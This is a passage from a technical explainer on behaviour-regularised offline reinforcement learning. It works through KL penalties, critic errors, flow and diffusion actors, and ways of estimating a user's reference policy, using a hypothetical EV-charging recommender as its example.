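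For the reverse KL, the formula extends to sequences. Hong and colleagues give the optimal policy at each step as the reference probability times the exponential of a Q-value divided by the coefficient, as in the single-decision case. This Q-value is the ordinary expected return minus the KL penalties that the actor will incur at later steps, so a critic trained on external reward alone doesn't produce the optimal policy for the whole sequence.

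## Where the regulariser enters training

The formulas for the best policy took the critic's values as given. In training, the actor and the critic change together, and errors in each affect the other. A designer can add the penalty to the actor's loss alone or also to the critic's targets. This choice matters only when the task involves a sequence of decisions.

### One update on logged data

Wu and colleagues cover both options with one pair of equations, the core of behaviour regularised actor-critic (BRAC). With the reverse KL penalty and a cloned policy $\hat\pi_b$ as the reference, the critic minimises

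$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D},\;a'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r+\gamma\big(\bar Q(s',a')-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_b)(s')\big)-Q(s,a)\big)^2\Big]$$

and the actor maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi_b)(s)\Big]$$

Wu and colleagues call the method a value penalty if $\alpha$ is positive in both equations, and policy regularisation if $\alpha$ is zero only in the critic's equation.

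An update starts with a stored transition. Suppose the made-up driver charged at B on Monday for a reward of −0.4, and the next state is Thursday evening. As in the earlier example, Thursday's critic values for A, B and C are −2, −1 and 0, and their past shares are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The actor currently chooses them with probabilities 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

Next comes the critic's target. The actor's expected value on Thursday is −1.19, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the plain target is −0.4 + 0.99 × (−1.19) = −1.58. The actor's divergence from the record on Thursday is 0.25, so at $\alpha = 1$ the penalised target is −0.4 + 0.99 × (−1.19 − 0.25) = −1.83. The critic's estimate for charging at B on Monday then moves a small step toward whichever target the designer chose. (Most programs sample one next action instead of averaging over all of them, and can estimate the divergence from the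 same sample, as $\log\pi(a'|s')-\log\hat\pi_b(a'|s')$.)

The actor's update uses Monday's state. It subtracts $\alpha\log(\pi(a|s)/\hat\pi_b(a|s))$ from each station's value and makes stations with an above-average result more likely. If the actor starts as an exact copy of the clone, this correction is zero for every station, so the penalty doesn't change the first step. It pulls the actor toward the record only once the actor has moved away from the clone. With Thursday's numbers, the corrected value at probabilities (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) is −1.44 for all three stations, so the actor stops there. The slow copy $\bar Q$ then moves a little toward the critic, and the program draws another transition.

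An imitation loss trains the actor directly on logged actions, so it does not need a separate clone of the user's behaviour. The actor's loss is $-(1-\varepsilon)Q(s,\tilde a)-\varepsilon\log\pi(a|s)$, where $\tilde a$ is an action sampled from the actor and $a$ is the logged action. *ReBRAC-v2* (Tarasov and Katzschmann, 2026) gives a general form with an additional critic-side version, which compares the actor's next action with the logged next action and has its own coefficient.

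A critic-side penalty changes which situations the system steers toward. Suppose charging at C tonight gives a reward of −0.4 but leaves the car across town on Thursday, where the only free charger is one the driver has chosen on 2% of visits from there. Charging at B gives −0.6 and leaves the car near the usual stations. If Thursday is worth −0.8 after C and −1 after B, the discounted totals without a penalty are −1.19 for C and −1.59 for B, so the system chooses C. Choosing the 2% charger for certain has a divergence of $\log 50 = 3.9$. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a penalised critic lowers C's total to −3.13, so the system chooses B. With an actor-only penalty, the system would send the car across town, and the penalty would then push it away from the only sensible choice there.

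### Extrapolation error

The critic's target depends on an action the actor chose, which may not appear in the log. *Behavior Preference Regression for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasan and Knottenbelt, 2025) attributes extrapolation error to the combination of learning from another policy's data, building targets from the critic's own estimates, and using a network to generalise between examples.

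Suppose every station's true value on Thursday is 0, and the critic is right about all but one, which the driver has never visited and the critic overvalues by 5. An actor that follows the critic picks that station, so the target for Monday's action is 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 too high. If the actor keeps choosing actions that lead there, the value of the action before Monday's ends up 4.90 too high, and fifty stops back the error is still about 3. Because the log is fixed, it will never include the visit that would correct the estimate, and further training only spreads the error. *Know Your Boundaries* (Goo and Niekum, 2022) describes a cycle in which the actor picks overestimated actions and its choices feed the overestimates back into the critic's targets until training diverges.

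How much a penalty helps depends on where it enters training. The table shows how far Monday's target is above its correct value of 0, assuming that the cloned policy gives the overvalued station a probability of 0.001 and that the actor has reached its optimum.

| α | No penalty | Actor only | Actor and critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.95 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 4.95 | 4.74 | 1.55 |

At $\alpha = 0.5$ the actor picks the bad station 96% of the time, and the actor-only penalty hardly helps. The critic-side penalty still removes about two thirds of the error, because the target subtracts a penalty for the departure from the user's past behaviour that inflated it.

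In *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured the actor's side of this cycle on simulated robot tasks. They defined a region meant to hold 95% of a cloned actor's actions, then trained three actors from the same starting point. The share of actions outside the region was 6.8% with cloning alone, 16.8% with an actor that followed the critic under a cloning term, and 31.3% with advantage-weighted cloning, which copies logged actions in proportion to how good they look. The critics also tended to rate actions outside the region more highly, which is consistent with the cycle.

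### What BRAC's experiments found

Wu and colleagues compared the options on four simulated locomotion tasks: ant, half-cheetah, hopper and walker. For each task, they partly trained a controller online and used it to record five datasets of one million transitions each. One dataset has no added noise. In each of the other four, 40% of the transitions come from the controller, 40% from a noisy version of it and 20% from random movement.

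Penalising the critic's target as well as the actor did slightly better than penalising the actor alone in most cases, though it was slightly more sensitive to its settings. Scores were similar whether the divergence was maximum mean discrepancy, the KL divergence or the Wasserstein distance (which measures how far probability has to move). The number of critics mattered more. With a single critic, training sometimes failed, notably on the walker. Using two critics prevented most of these failures, and using four was little better than using two. Using the lower of two estimates in the target usually worked slightly better than the more elaborate mixtures in earlier methods.

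Some regularisation toward the recorded behaviour was clearly necessary. Soft actor-critic, a standard method without it, worked on the half-cheetah task but failed on the other three. Plain behaviour cloning never outperformed the partly trained controller.

In these comparisons, Wu and colleagues tried 30 combinations of learning rate and penalty strength for every variant and task, and kept the one that scored best in the simulator. A charging company would not have that option. They also checked whether the critic's average estimate could replace the simulator for choosing these settings, but it was a poor guide to actual performance. Their deployed policies sampled ten actions at each step and took the one the critic rated highest, so they followed the critic more closely than the penalised actors themselves did.

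The result on divergences may not carry over to charging either. Wu and colleagues suspect that the noise in their data varied the states more than the actions within one state. They expect the choice of divergence to matter more for one-step decisions, and choosing a charging station resembles a one-step decision.

### Why a small divergence is not enough

Zhang and colleagues, who developed BRAC+, argue that staying near the record does not by itself keep the critic stable. Let $\Delta Q$ be the change in the critic's estimates from one round of training to the next. Pinsker's inequality gives

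$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_b}[\Delta Q]\big|\;\le\;\big(\max_a \Delta Q(s,a)-\min_a \Delta Q(s,a)\big)\;\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)/2}$$

The bracket is the gap between the largest and smallest change. Zhang and colleagues use the largest absolute change instead, which can make the bound half as large as it should be. A divergence of 0.02 makes the square root 0.1, so if the gap is at most 1, the changes in the actor's and the record's average values can differ by at most 0.1. But if the estimate for one unfamiliar action jumps by 1,000 while the others stay the same, the bound is 100, because the KL penalty limits how much probability moves but not the critic's error on the actions it moves to.

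Zhang and colleagues prove that the actor's estimated value rises in every round if the actor can always find a policy to which the critic gives a higher value and the average estimate for recorded behaviour rises by more than the bound above. They expect this in states with little data, where the critic's estimates change steeply from one action to the next. The second condition is demanding, and a sequence that always rises can still level off, so the theorem shows how values could diverge but doesn't prove that they will. Their experiments are more direct evidence, because the critic's values diverged on three of the six datasets they examined when only the actor was penalised.

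Their remedy adds a term to the critic's loss that penalises steepness:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\|\nabla_a Q(s,a)\|\big]\;f\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_b)\big)$$

The function $f$ increases with the divergence, so the critic becomes flatter where the actor has diverged further, and the actor gains less by diverging more. On 12 datasets from D4RL, a collection of logged control tasks on which random behaviour scores about 0 and an expert about 100, BRAC+ averaged 55.6, compared with 31.4 for the better version of BRAC. Nearly all of the gain came from datasets that mix several policies. BRAC+ also changed how it estimates the KL divergence, so the gradient term accounts for only part of the gain. On one hopper dataset, training with maximum mean discrepancy did better without the gradient term, because the flatter critic lost some correct generalisation. The term also requires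 continuous actions, such as a charging hour, because the critic has no slope to penalise when the action is a choice from a list of stations.

### Implicit regularisation

Some methods pull toward the record without an explicit penalty. Advantage-weighted cloning starts from the optimum under a reverse KL penalty, $\beta(a)e^{Q(a)/\alpha}/Z$, and fits the actor to it by supervised learning. Logged actions already occur at the rate $\beta$, so the actor only has to copy them with weights:

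$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[e^{A(s,a)/\alpha}\,\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the advantage. The made-up driver's advantages for A, B and C are −0.35, 0.65 and 1.65, so at $\alpha=1$ each visit has a weight of 0.70, 1.92 or 5.21 respectively. If the log has 70, 25 and 5 visits, the weighted shares are 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21, which is exactly the penalised optimum, and no clone is needed. At $\alpha=0.25$, however, the five visits to C make up 91% of the total weight, so the actor learns mostly from five examples.

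*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) compared weighted cloning with an actor trained with the critic's gradient and an imitation loss. The gradient method matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings, sometimes by a wide margin (a score of 131 against 78 on one simulated cheetah task).

Weighted copying can also use actions that are not in the log. In *Offline Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning Scales to Large Models*, Springenberg, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2024) draw ten actions from a delayed copy of the actor, weight them by the exponential of their value, and train the actor to imitate them. The delayed copy is also the reference policy in their KL term, so that term does not keep the actor near the data. A separate imitation loss does this. It has weight $\varepsilon$ and the value-weighted part has weight $1-\varepsilon$,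 as in Li and colleagues' charging objective. Springenberg and colleagues found that the imitation loss was the only extra term they needed for stable training. Their models, the largest with about a billion parameters, learned 132 control tasks and outperformed cloning.

Other methods change the critic so that it never evaluates an unseen action. The simplest, SARSA, builds the target from the next action in the log. This critic estimates the value of the driver's past behaviour, so the actor can improve on that behaviour by only one step. Implicit Q-learning goes further and fits a state value $V(s)$ to the values of logged actions with an asymmetric squared error, which is weighted by $\tau$ when $V(s)$ is below an action's value and by $1-\tau$ when it is above. For the driver's values of −2, −1 and 0, the average is −1.65. The fitted value is −1.07 at $\tau=0.9$ and −0.28 at $\tau=0.99$,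 approaching the best logged action's value of 0.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), introduced by Kumar and co-workers in 2020, lets the critic evaluate unseen actions but lowers their estimates. It adds $\alpha\,(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[Q]-\mathbb{E}_{\beta}[Q])$ to the critic's loss. Goo and Niekum express the effect as a deduction proportional to $\pi(a)/\beta(a)-1$. If the actor always picks C, with its 5% share, C's value falls by 19 units, while A's and B's each rise by one. Averaged over the actor's choices, the deduction equals the chi-squared divergence, so a conservative critic amounts to a chi-squared penalty on the policy.

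For the reverse KL penalty, Goo and Niekum prove an exact correspondence. Let $p(s,a)$ be any deduction from the critic's values and $\pi_p$ the policy proportional to $e^{-p}$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_p)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[Q-p]+H(\pi)-Z(s),\qquad Z(s)=\log\sum_a e^{-p(s,a)}$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. Penalising the policy is therefore the same as deducting $p$ from the critic and rewarding variety. If $p$ is minus the log of the driver's past share, the deductions for A, B and C are 0.36, 1.39 and 3.00, $Z$ is zero, and a softmax of the reduced values again gives 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21.

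For other deductions, a program can leave out $Z(s)$ only if it is nearly the same in every state. Goo and Niekum recommend deducing zero for actions whose probability in the record is above a threshold and infinity for the rest. $Z(s)$ is then the log of the number of permitted actions. Leaving out $Z(s)$ would raise the value of a place with ten familiar stations by 1.6 relative to a place with two.

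They prefer this rule because a penalty based on frequency can stop the policy from choosing a good action that rarely appears in the log. The rule suits a designer who only wants to keep the critic within its data. It would be much less suitable for a driver with strong habits, since it treats a station with 70% of past visits and one with 5% as equally acceptable.

A conservative critic's penalty can be too indiscriminate. Lin and colleagues varied CQL's coefficient on a block-moving task. The actor stayed closest to cloned behaviour at a coefficient of 2, but its success rate was highest at 10 and fell beyond that, perhaps because the critic could no longer separate good familiar actions from bad ones. In *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Park and colleagues (2026) penalise the critic's value for an action only where a model of past behaviour gives that action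 low density. The penalty is zero above a density threshold and grows to full strength as the density falls to zero. They argue that when good actions are rare in the log, a penalty on the actor alone can't be set well, because a weak one lets the actor choose overvalued unseen actions and a strong one makes it imitate mostly poor choices. With a targeted penalty on the critic, the actor's penalty can stay weak.

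### Diffusion and flow actors

A bell-curve actor can fail for the driver who charges at either 8:00 or 18:00, because its most likely suggestion is 13:00. Diffusion and flow models can represent both peaks. A diffusion actor turns random noise into an action through a series of small denoising steps. A flow actor moves the noise along a learned velocity field, typically in about ten steps. Both are easy to train by cloning but awkward to combine with a critic, because the gradients of the final action's value have to pass back through every step. Diffusion also makes the probability of an action, and therefore the KL penalty, hard to compute.

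Gao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the second problem by penalising the denoising steps instead of the action. Each step is a Gaussian with fixed variance, so its divergence from the corresponding step of a cloned diffusion model is the squared distance between the two means, divided by twice the variance. They add the sum of these divergences to both the actor's objective and the critic's target as a penalty.

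Penalising the divergence between the policy's denoising process and the clone's provably gives the same best policy as a KL penalty on the actions themselves. The divergence between two denoising processes equals the divergence between their final actions plus a term for reaching the same action by different routes. The best policy can follow the clone's routes to each action and change only how often it reaches that action, so this term is zero. A second set of critics estimates the value of partly denoised actions, so that training doesn't have to send gradients through the whole denoising chain.

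On D4RL, their method averaged 94.7 over nine locomotion datasets and 83.7 over six in which a simulated ant finds its way through a maze. The best earlier results in their comparison were 92.9 and 79.1. Versions with simpler actors learned faster but generally ended with lower scores.

Park, Li and Levine (2025), in *Flow Q-Learning*, avoid the long gradient path by training two policies. A flow policy only clones the log. A separate actor maps noise $z$ to an action in a single step and minimises

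$$-Q\big(s,\mu_\omega(s,z)\big)+\alpha\,\big\|\mu_\omega(s,z)-\mu_\theta(s,z)\big\|^2$$

where $\mu_\omega$ is the one-step actor and $\mu_\theta$ is the flow clone, both starting from the same noise. The critic's target has no penalty. The squared distance is an upper bound on a squared Wasserstein distance, so it depends on how far an action moves. A suggestion of 18:10 to a driver who always charges at 18:00 costs almost nothing, whereas the KL divergence could treat it as no closer to the record than 13:00. Choosing between stations has no such natural distance unless the designer supplies one.

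Park, Li and Levine tested flow Q-learning mainly on OGBench, a newer set of robot tasks, because they considered the standard D4RL tasks saturated. It succeeded 43.8% of the time on average over 50 OGBench tasks. ReBRAC, a tuned method with a simple actor, reached 31.0%. A version of flow Q-learning that sends gradients through all the flow steps reached 28.6%, and weighted cloning of a flow reached 16.0%. Most of the benefit therefore came from how they trained the actor rather than from the flow model alone.

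More expressive actors do not always score higher. On five tasks in which an ant navigates a maze from images, scores in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) average 87.4 for ReBRAC and 38.2 for flow Q-learning, which has the more expressive actor.

Tarasov and Katzschmann have since rebuilt ReBRAC as ReBRAC-v2, whose single actor is a normalising flow that generates an action in one pass and gives its exact probability. The actor loss combines the critic's value with the imitation loss and two measures of distance from the logged action. Training starts with 100,000 steps of pure cloning, then 200,000 steps in which only the critic learns, after which the actor and critic learn together. ReBRAC-v2 averages 74.8 on the same 50 OGBench tasks, against 52.3 for the next-best method in their comparison, and 90.2 on D4RL's ant mazes.

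They dropped the critic-side penalty because it had made little difference in the original ReBRAC and required another coefficient. The small advantage BRAC found for that penalty therefore no longer looks decisive, at least for raising scores. But these robot benchmarks measure only reward, so they would not show the penalty's benefit in a recommender that should avoid leaving drivers out of reach of their usual stations.

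The large gain also needs careful interpretation. Tarasov and Katzschmann developed their design by testing about 600 configurations on six of the benchmark's tasks, which requires a simulator. At deployment, the program samples 32 actions, adjusts each one along the critic's gradient, and executes the one whose lowest estimate among four critics is highest. Part of the improvement over the logged behaviour therefore happens after training, when the regulariser no longer applies.

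### Whether the actor or the critic holds performance back

Until about 2024, most researchers attributed poor performance to the critic. Park, Frans and colleagues challenged this by varying how much data the actor and critic each received and which method trained them. They found that the method used to turn values into a policy often affected performance more than the method used to learn the values. They also found that actors often did well in situations like those in the logged data but badly in the new ones they met after deployment.

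Lin and colleagues go further and don't train the actor on the critic at all. Their actor is a frozen clone that proposes several actions, and the critic picks one. Across 30 robot tasks this raised the success rate from 47.9% to 68.5% with the same kind of critic, and even a plain Q-learning critic worked well. The number of proposals, $N$, replaces the penalty coefficient. Choosing the best of $N$ samples can't make any action more than $N$ times as likely as under the clone, so the KL divergence is at most $\log N$. With the made-up driver's shares, four proposals give the three actions probabilities of 0.24, 0.57 and 0.19, and 32 proposals give C a probability of 0.81. A designer can change $N$ without retraining anything. But in the flow Q-learning experiments, a similar method averaged only 30.2%, well below the trained one-step actor. That method used an implicit Q-learning critic,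 which Lin and colleagues found weaker than plain Q-learning in most of their environments, so the critic may explain part of the difference.

Work since 2025 has returned to the critic, especially for long tasks. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) replaces the one-step target with the sum of several logged rewards plus one value estimate, so errors pass through fewer estimates. That change alone substantially improved scaling and final performance on many tasks. Shortening the actor's horizon also helped, but on different tasks. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

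The critic can also learn the whole distribution of returns instead of the average. On four block-moving tasks, scores in *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) average 31 for flow Q-learning and 69 for Value Flows, a method with such a critic. *Quantile-Coupled Flow Matching for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a cleaner test by keeping flow Q-learning's actor and changing only the critic. It describes the benefit more modestly, as "competitive and sometimes beneficial". Such critics also require more computation, according to *Towards Efficient and Expressive Offline RL via Flow-Anchored Noise-conditioned Q-Learning* (2026).

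No single part limits performance on every task. The evidence points most strongly to the critic when rewards arrive many steps later, and to the actor when the log mixes several ways of acting. ReBRAC-v2 changed both at once, so its lead doesn't show which one was the limit. The limit is easier to identify in a recommender with a handful of stations. Three adjustable scores can represent any policy there, so a more expressive actor wouldn't help. The weak point is the critic's estimate for station C, which depends on five visits.

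## Estimating the reference policy from a user's history

Five visits to station C are weak evidence about the driver's tastes as well as about the station. The formulas so far used the made-up driver's shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 as if they were known, but five visits out of 100 are compatible with a long-run share of about 2% to 11%. The reverse KL penalty for always recommending C could therefore be from 3.9, if the share is 2%, down to 2.2, if it is 11%. Most real records are shorter than 100 visits. The data that Li and colleagues used average about 24 charges per driver in Dundee and 11 in Glasgow.

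### From counts to predictions of the next choice

The simplest estimate of the behaviour policy is each station's share of past visits, $\hat\beta(a)=n_a/n$, where $n_a$ is the number of visits to station $a$ and $n$ is the total number of visits. A behaviour-cloning model that ignores the state gives the same estimate.

Visit counts ignore the order of the visits. Suppose a driver repeatedly visits stations A, A, B in that order. Counts always give A a probability of two thirds. A one-step table, which uses only the previous visit, gives A a probability of one after B and one half after A. A two-step table, which uses the previous two visits, predicts every choice correctly. But these tables need more data. With eight stations, counts require estimating 8 shares, while the one-step table has 64 entries and the two-step table has 512. For a driver with 24 recorded charges, most of the entries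 in either table would be empty.

Neural sequence models can estimate the reference policy without a separate entry for every possible history. In the usual version, which Xiao and Wang (2021) describe in *A General Offline Reinforcement Learning Framework for Interactive Recommendation*, a network takes the items a user has chosen so far and gives every available item a probability of being chosen next. The network is trained by ordinary behaviour cloning, with the sequence of past choices as the state.

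Li and colleagues' actor is a model of this kind. Its input is the driver's last five charges, each described by its time, its station, the distance from the previous station, and counts of 76 types of place (such as schools, restaurants and hospitals) within 600 metres. Such descriptions let a model treat two stations as similar even if the driver has visited only one of them.

### Three charges at one of eight stations

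If a new driver in a town with eight charging stations has charged three times, always at station A, raw counts give A a probability of 1 and the other seven a probability of 0. A reverse KL penalty toward these probabilities then rules out the other seven stations at every value of $\alpha$. Three visits are too few to justify that, because a driver who picks A only 60% of the time has about a one in five chance of choosing it three times in a row.

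Add-one smoothing adds one visit to every station's count. A then has probability 4/11, and each of the other seven stations has probability 1/11. If all eight are equally good, the optimal policy matches these probabilities. Another station becomes more likely than A once its critic value exceeds A's by more than $\alpha\log 4$, or about $1.4\alpha$.

The amount of smoothing depends on the number of stations, which makes little sense. In Dundee, with 44 stations, the same three visits would give A a probability of 4/47, or 9%, and leave 91% for stations the driver has never used. An alternative is to mix the estimate with a uniform policy in fixed proportions. *RL-PLUS* (2025), a paper on training language models, proves that an equal mix minimises the expected squared error if the unknown behaviour policy is equally likely to be the estimate or the uniform policy. For the new driver, the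 mix gives A 0.56 and the others 0.06 each. However, the uniform policy still has half the weight after a thousand visits, whereas the effect of add-one smoothing fades as visits accumulate.

Smoothing also weakens the protection against extrapolation error. Suppose all eight stations are equally good but the critic overvalues one unvisited station by 5. With raw counts as the reference policy, the actor never recommends that station. With add-one smoothing and $\alpha=1$, the actor recommends it 94% of the time. This is one way an actor can exploit an imitator's uncertainty. A designer who wants to respect the driver's tastes should still smooth, because absence from a short record is weak evidence of dislike, but one who distrusts the critic has a reason not to, or else needs a separate safeguard on the critic.

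### Borrowing from other people

A uniform prior treats the busiest station in town and a broken one behind a warehouse as equally likely. Other drivers' records provide a better starting point. If $p_a$ is station $a$'s share of everyone's visits, the blended estimate is

$$\hat\beta(a)=\frac{n_a+\kappa\,p_a}{n+\kappa}=\frac{n}{n+\kappa}\cdot\frac{n_a}{n}+\frac{\kappa}{n+\kappa}\,p_a$$

The prior strength $\kappa$ is the number of imaginary visits that the population contributes. Add-one smoothing is the case where $p_a=1/8$ and $\kappa=8$. Suppose instead that A has 10% of the town's visits, D has 30% and H has 2%, and that $\kappa=5$. After three charges at A, the new driver's estimated probabilities are 0.44 for A, 0.19 for D and 0.01 for H. After thirty charges at A, they are 0.87, 0.04 and 0.003.

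*Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) uses a similar scheme to recommend items from a fixed catalogue to new users. It sorts earlier users into groups and averages the groups' response rates, weighted by how likely the new user is to belong to each. The prior has the same strength for every user and item, so a new user's responses can shift it even when an item has thousands of old records.

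Marketing researchers apply the same idea to tastes instead of shares. A choice model gives each option a utility, which is a weighted sum of attributes such as price and distance, and the weights describe one person's tastes. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, set out the standard formula for blending a person's own estimate $\hat w_i$ with the population mean $\mu$:

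$$\bar w_i=(I-B_i)\,\hat w_i+B_i\,\mu,\qquad B_i=\left(I+\Sigma X_i^\top X_i/\sigma^2\right)^{-1}$$

Here $X_i$ holds the attributes from the person's past choices, $\Sigma$ describes how much tastes vary across people, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in each choice. The formula is exact for a linear model and approximate for choices among options. With no data, $B_i$ is the identity matrix and the estimate for this person is the population's tastes. $B_i$ shrinks toward zero as the record grows. It also shrinks when $\Sigma$ is large, because other people's tastes then predict this person's poorly. For the same reason, $\kappa$ should be small in a town where drivers have strong habits that differ from one driver to the next.

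Pooling harms estimates most for unusual people. If the new driver uses a wheelchair and can't reach the chargers at D, the blended estimate still gives D 19% after three charges. Liu and Zhang report that this pull toward the mean distorts estimates most for atypical shoppers with 10 to 40 recorded purchases, a range that includes the averages in both Scottish cities. On a panel of yogurt purchases, they compared the standard method, which assumes that tastes follow a bell curve across the population, with a pretrained model that uses a person's past choices as examples. The pretrained model predicted later purchases better and ran 16 times faster. For shoppers with very short histories, further training on the whole population's choices improved its predictions further.

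A clone trained on everyone's data without a driver identifier can't tell one driver from another. In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) show that a reference policy learns the average behaviour over any information hidden from it. They hid the goal so that a simulated body would learn to walk in a way that suits any destination. If the driver's identity is hidden instead, the reference policy learns the average behaviour of all drivers. If half the town always uses A and half always uses B, the penalty is $\log 2$ whether the policy sends an A driver to A or to B.

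Pooling also creates a privacy risk. In Li and colleagues' design, each driver's location and charging history stay in the car, and the server only broadcasts how busy the stations are. The exception is their shared warm-up training, which they justify by assuming that early records are safe to share without user details. That assumption is doubtful, because a sequence of stations and times can identify anyone with a regular routine. The blended estimate needs only one population share per station, which an operator can publish while the driver's own counts stay in the car. Even these shares can expose someone if only one or two people use a station, which could easily happen among the 47 drivers in the Glasgow data.

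*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) describes a newer approach that needs no other customers' records. It asks a language model how a person with a given profile would trade one attribute against another, for example how much a commuter would pay to save an hour of travel. It then converts the answers into the weights of a choice model and updates these by Bayes' rule as real choices arrive. On seven datasets covering transport, cars, beer and credit cards, this prior predicted people's choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed one before any of their choices were known. Judged by the probability it gave to actual choices, though, it only matched a prior fitted to about 6 to 40 surveyed people. On most datasets it performed almost as well without any information about the individual, so it mainly supplies typical tastes. It could replace the population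 shares in a town with no data, but not the driver's own record.

Arcanjo and colleagues also asked the language model for a plausible range around each answer. They had to widen these ranges about 16-fold before real choices updated the prior as fast as they updated one with a simple fixed spread. Using the disagreement among eight repeated answers as the spread also left the prior too narrow for real choices to move it. They tested only fairly small open models. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) instead questions the user, starting from patterns in population data and revising its estimate of the user's preferences after each answer.

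### Variance collapse in cloned policies

When actions are continuous, such as a charging hour or a robot's joint movement, a cloned policy needs a spread as well as a best guess. Many methods use a neural network to output the mean $\mu_0(s)$ and variance $\sigma_0^2(s)$ of a bell curve. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows that this variance shrinks in situations unlike the recorded ones, where it should grow. Behaviour cloning trains only on demonstrated situations, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) attributes this limitation to all its variants. Maximum likelihood fits the variance to the scatter of actions in those situations and leaves it uncontrolled elsewhere. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, the clone's variance was small near the demonstrations and close to zero away from them.

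A reverse KL penalty turns this false certainty into a strong pull. For an actor with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\sigma^2+(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2}-\frac12$$

and the reference policy's contribution to the actor's gradient contains the factor

$$\nabla_a\log\pi_0(a|s)=-\frac{a-\mu_0(s)}{\sigma_0^2(s)}$$

For a given distance from the clone's mean, the pull therefore grows as one over the variance. Suppose the clone's best guess is 18:00, the actor suggests 20:00, and the critic's value rises by 0.5 for each hour of delay. With a standard deviation of one hour and $\alpha=1$, the pull back toward 18:00 is 2, and the optimal suggestion is 18:30. With a standard deviation of six minutes, the pull is 200, and the optimum is 18 seconds after 18:00. If the driver is in an unfamiliar town, 18:00 may be a poor guess, but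 with the smaller standard deviation the penalty prevents the critic from correcting it.

Rudner and colleagues isolated the effect of the clone's variance in simulated locomotion tasks. They fixed the clone's mean to one that reaches 60% of the best possible performance, and set its variance in every state to 0.01, 0.005 or 0.001. As the variance fell, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the actor's returns collapsed or grew more slowly. At still smaller variances, the gradients became too large for the computer to represent. The critic's gradients exploded similarly.

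Several obvious ways to stop the cloned policy's variance from collapsing away from the demonstrations failed. Rewarding the clone for higher entropy, as Wu and colleagues did in BRAC, left the variance high near the demonstrations and low elsewhere, except in scattered regions. Penalising large network weights didn't help, and averaging several networks prevented the collapse only in some regions. A Laplace distribution has heavier tails than a Gaussian, and its pull on the actor grows as one over the scale instead of one over the scale squared. With a Laplace clone, the actor did slightly better on one locomotion task than a standard method that used no demonstrations, but it learned nothing useful on two hand tasks.

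Their solution is a Gaussian process, a model that predicts the action in a new situation from its similarity to each recorded one. In the simplest case, with one recorded situation, no noise, and a variance of 1 before any data, the variance of the predicted action is $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the new situation's similarity to the recorded one. This variance is 0 for an identical situation, 0.75 at a similarity of one half, and 1 for a situation with nothing in common. The penalty therefore keeps the actor close to the expert near the demonstrations and weakens elsewhere, so the actor can explore.

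The door task is the clearest test, because Rudner and colleagues gave every reference policy the same mean and changed only the variance. That mean alone opens the door about 80% of the time. Actors trained with variances from neural networks, including ensembles and networks with random dropout, reached a success rate of at most 20% and then got worse. Actors trained with the Gaussian process's variance succeeded close to 100% of the time. A badly estimated variance therefore made the actor much worse than the reference policy it started with.

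A variance that rises with distance from the data helped. The neural-network clones in this comparison already had a variance floor of about 0.01, which limits the size of the pull but doesn't weaken it in unfamiliar situations. There, the actor still receives a firm correction toward a mean that may be wrong.

The Gaussian process also needed little data. On the half-cheetah task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as fifteen. This is encouraging for short histories, although 1,000 steps of smooth motion are very different from three charges. The computation needed to evaluate the penalty grows with the square of the number of recorded points. A round of training on the half-cheetah took 16 seconds with 1,000 points and 47 with 15,000, instead of 12. A single driver's record would add almost no time, but Dundee's full log of about 19,000 charges would slow training noticeably.

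These experiments involve robot control, expert demonstrations, and actors that go on to learn by trial and error. The numerical explosion is less likely in a recommender that chooses among stations, because its penalty depends on the logarithm of a station's probability. Cutting that probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the penalty for recommending the station, from 6.9 to 13.8. The wrong pattern of certainty can still occur, because a softmax clone may give one station nearly all the probability in a situation absent from its training data.

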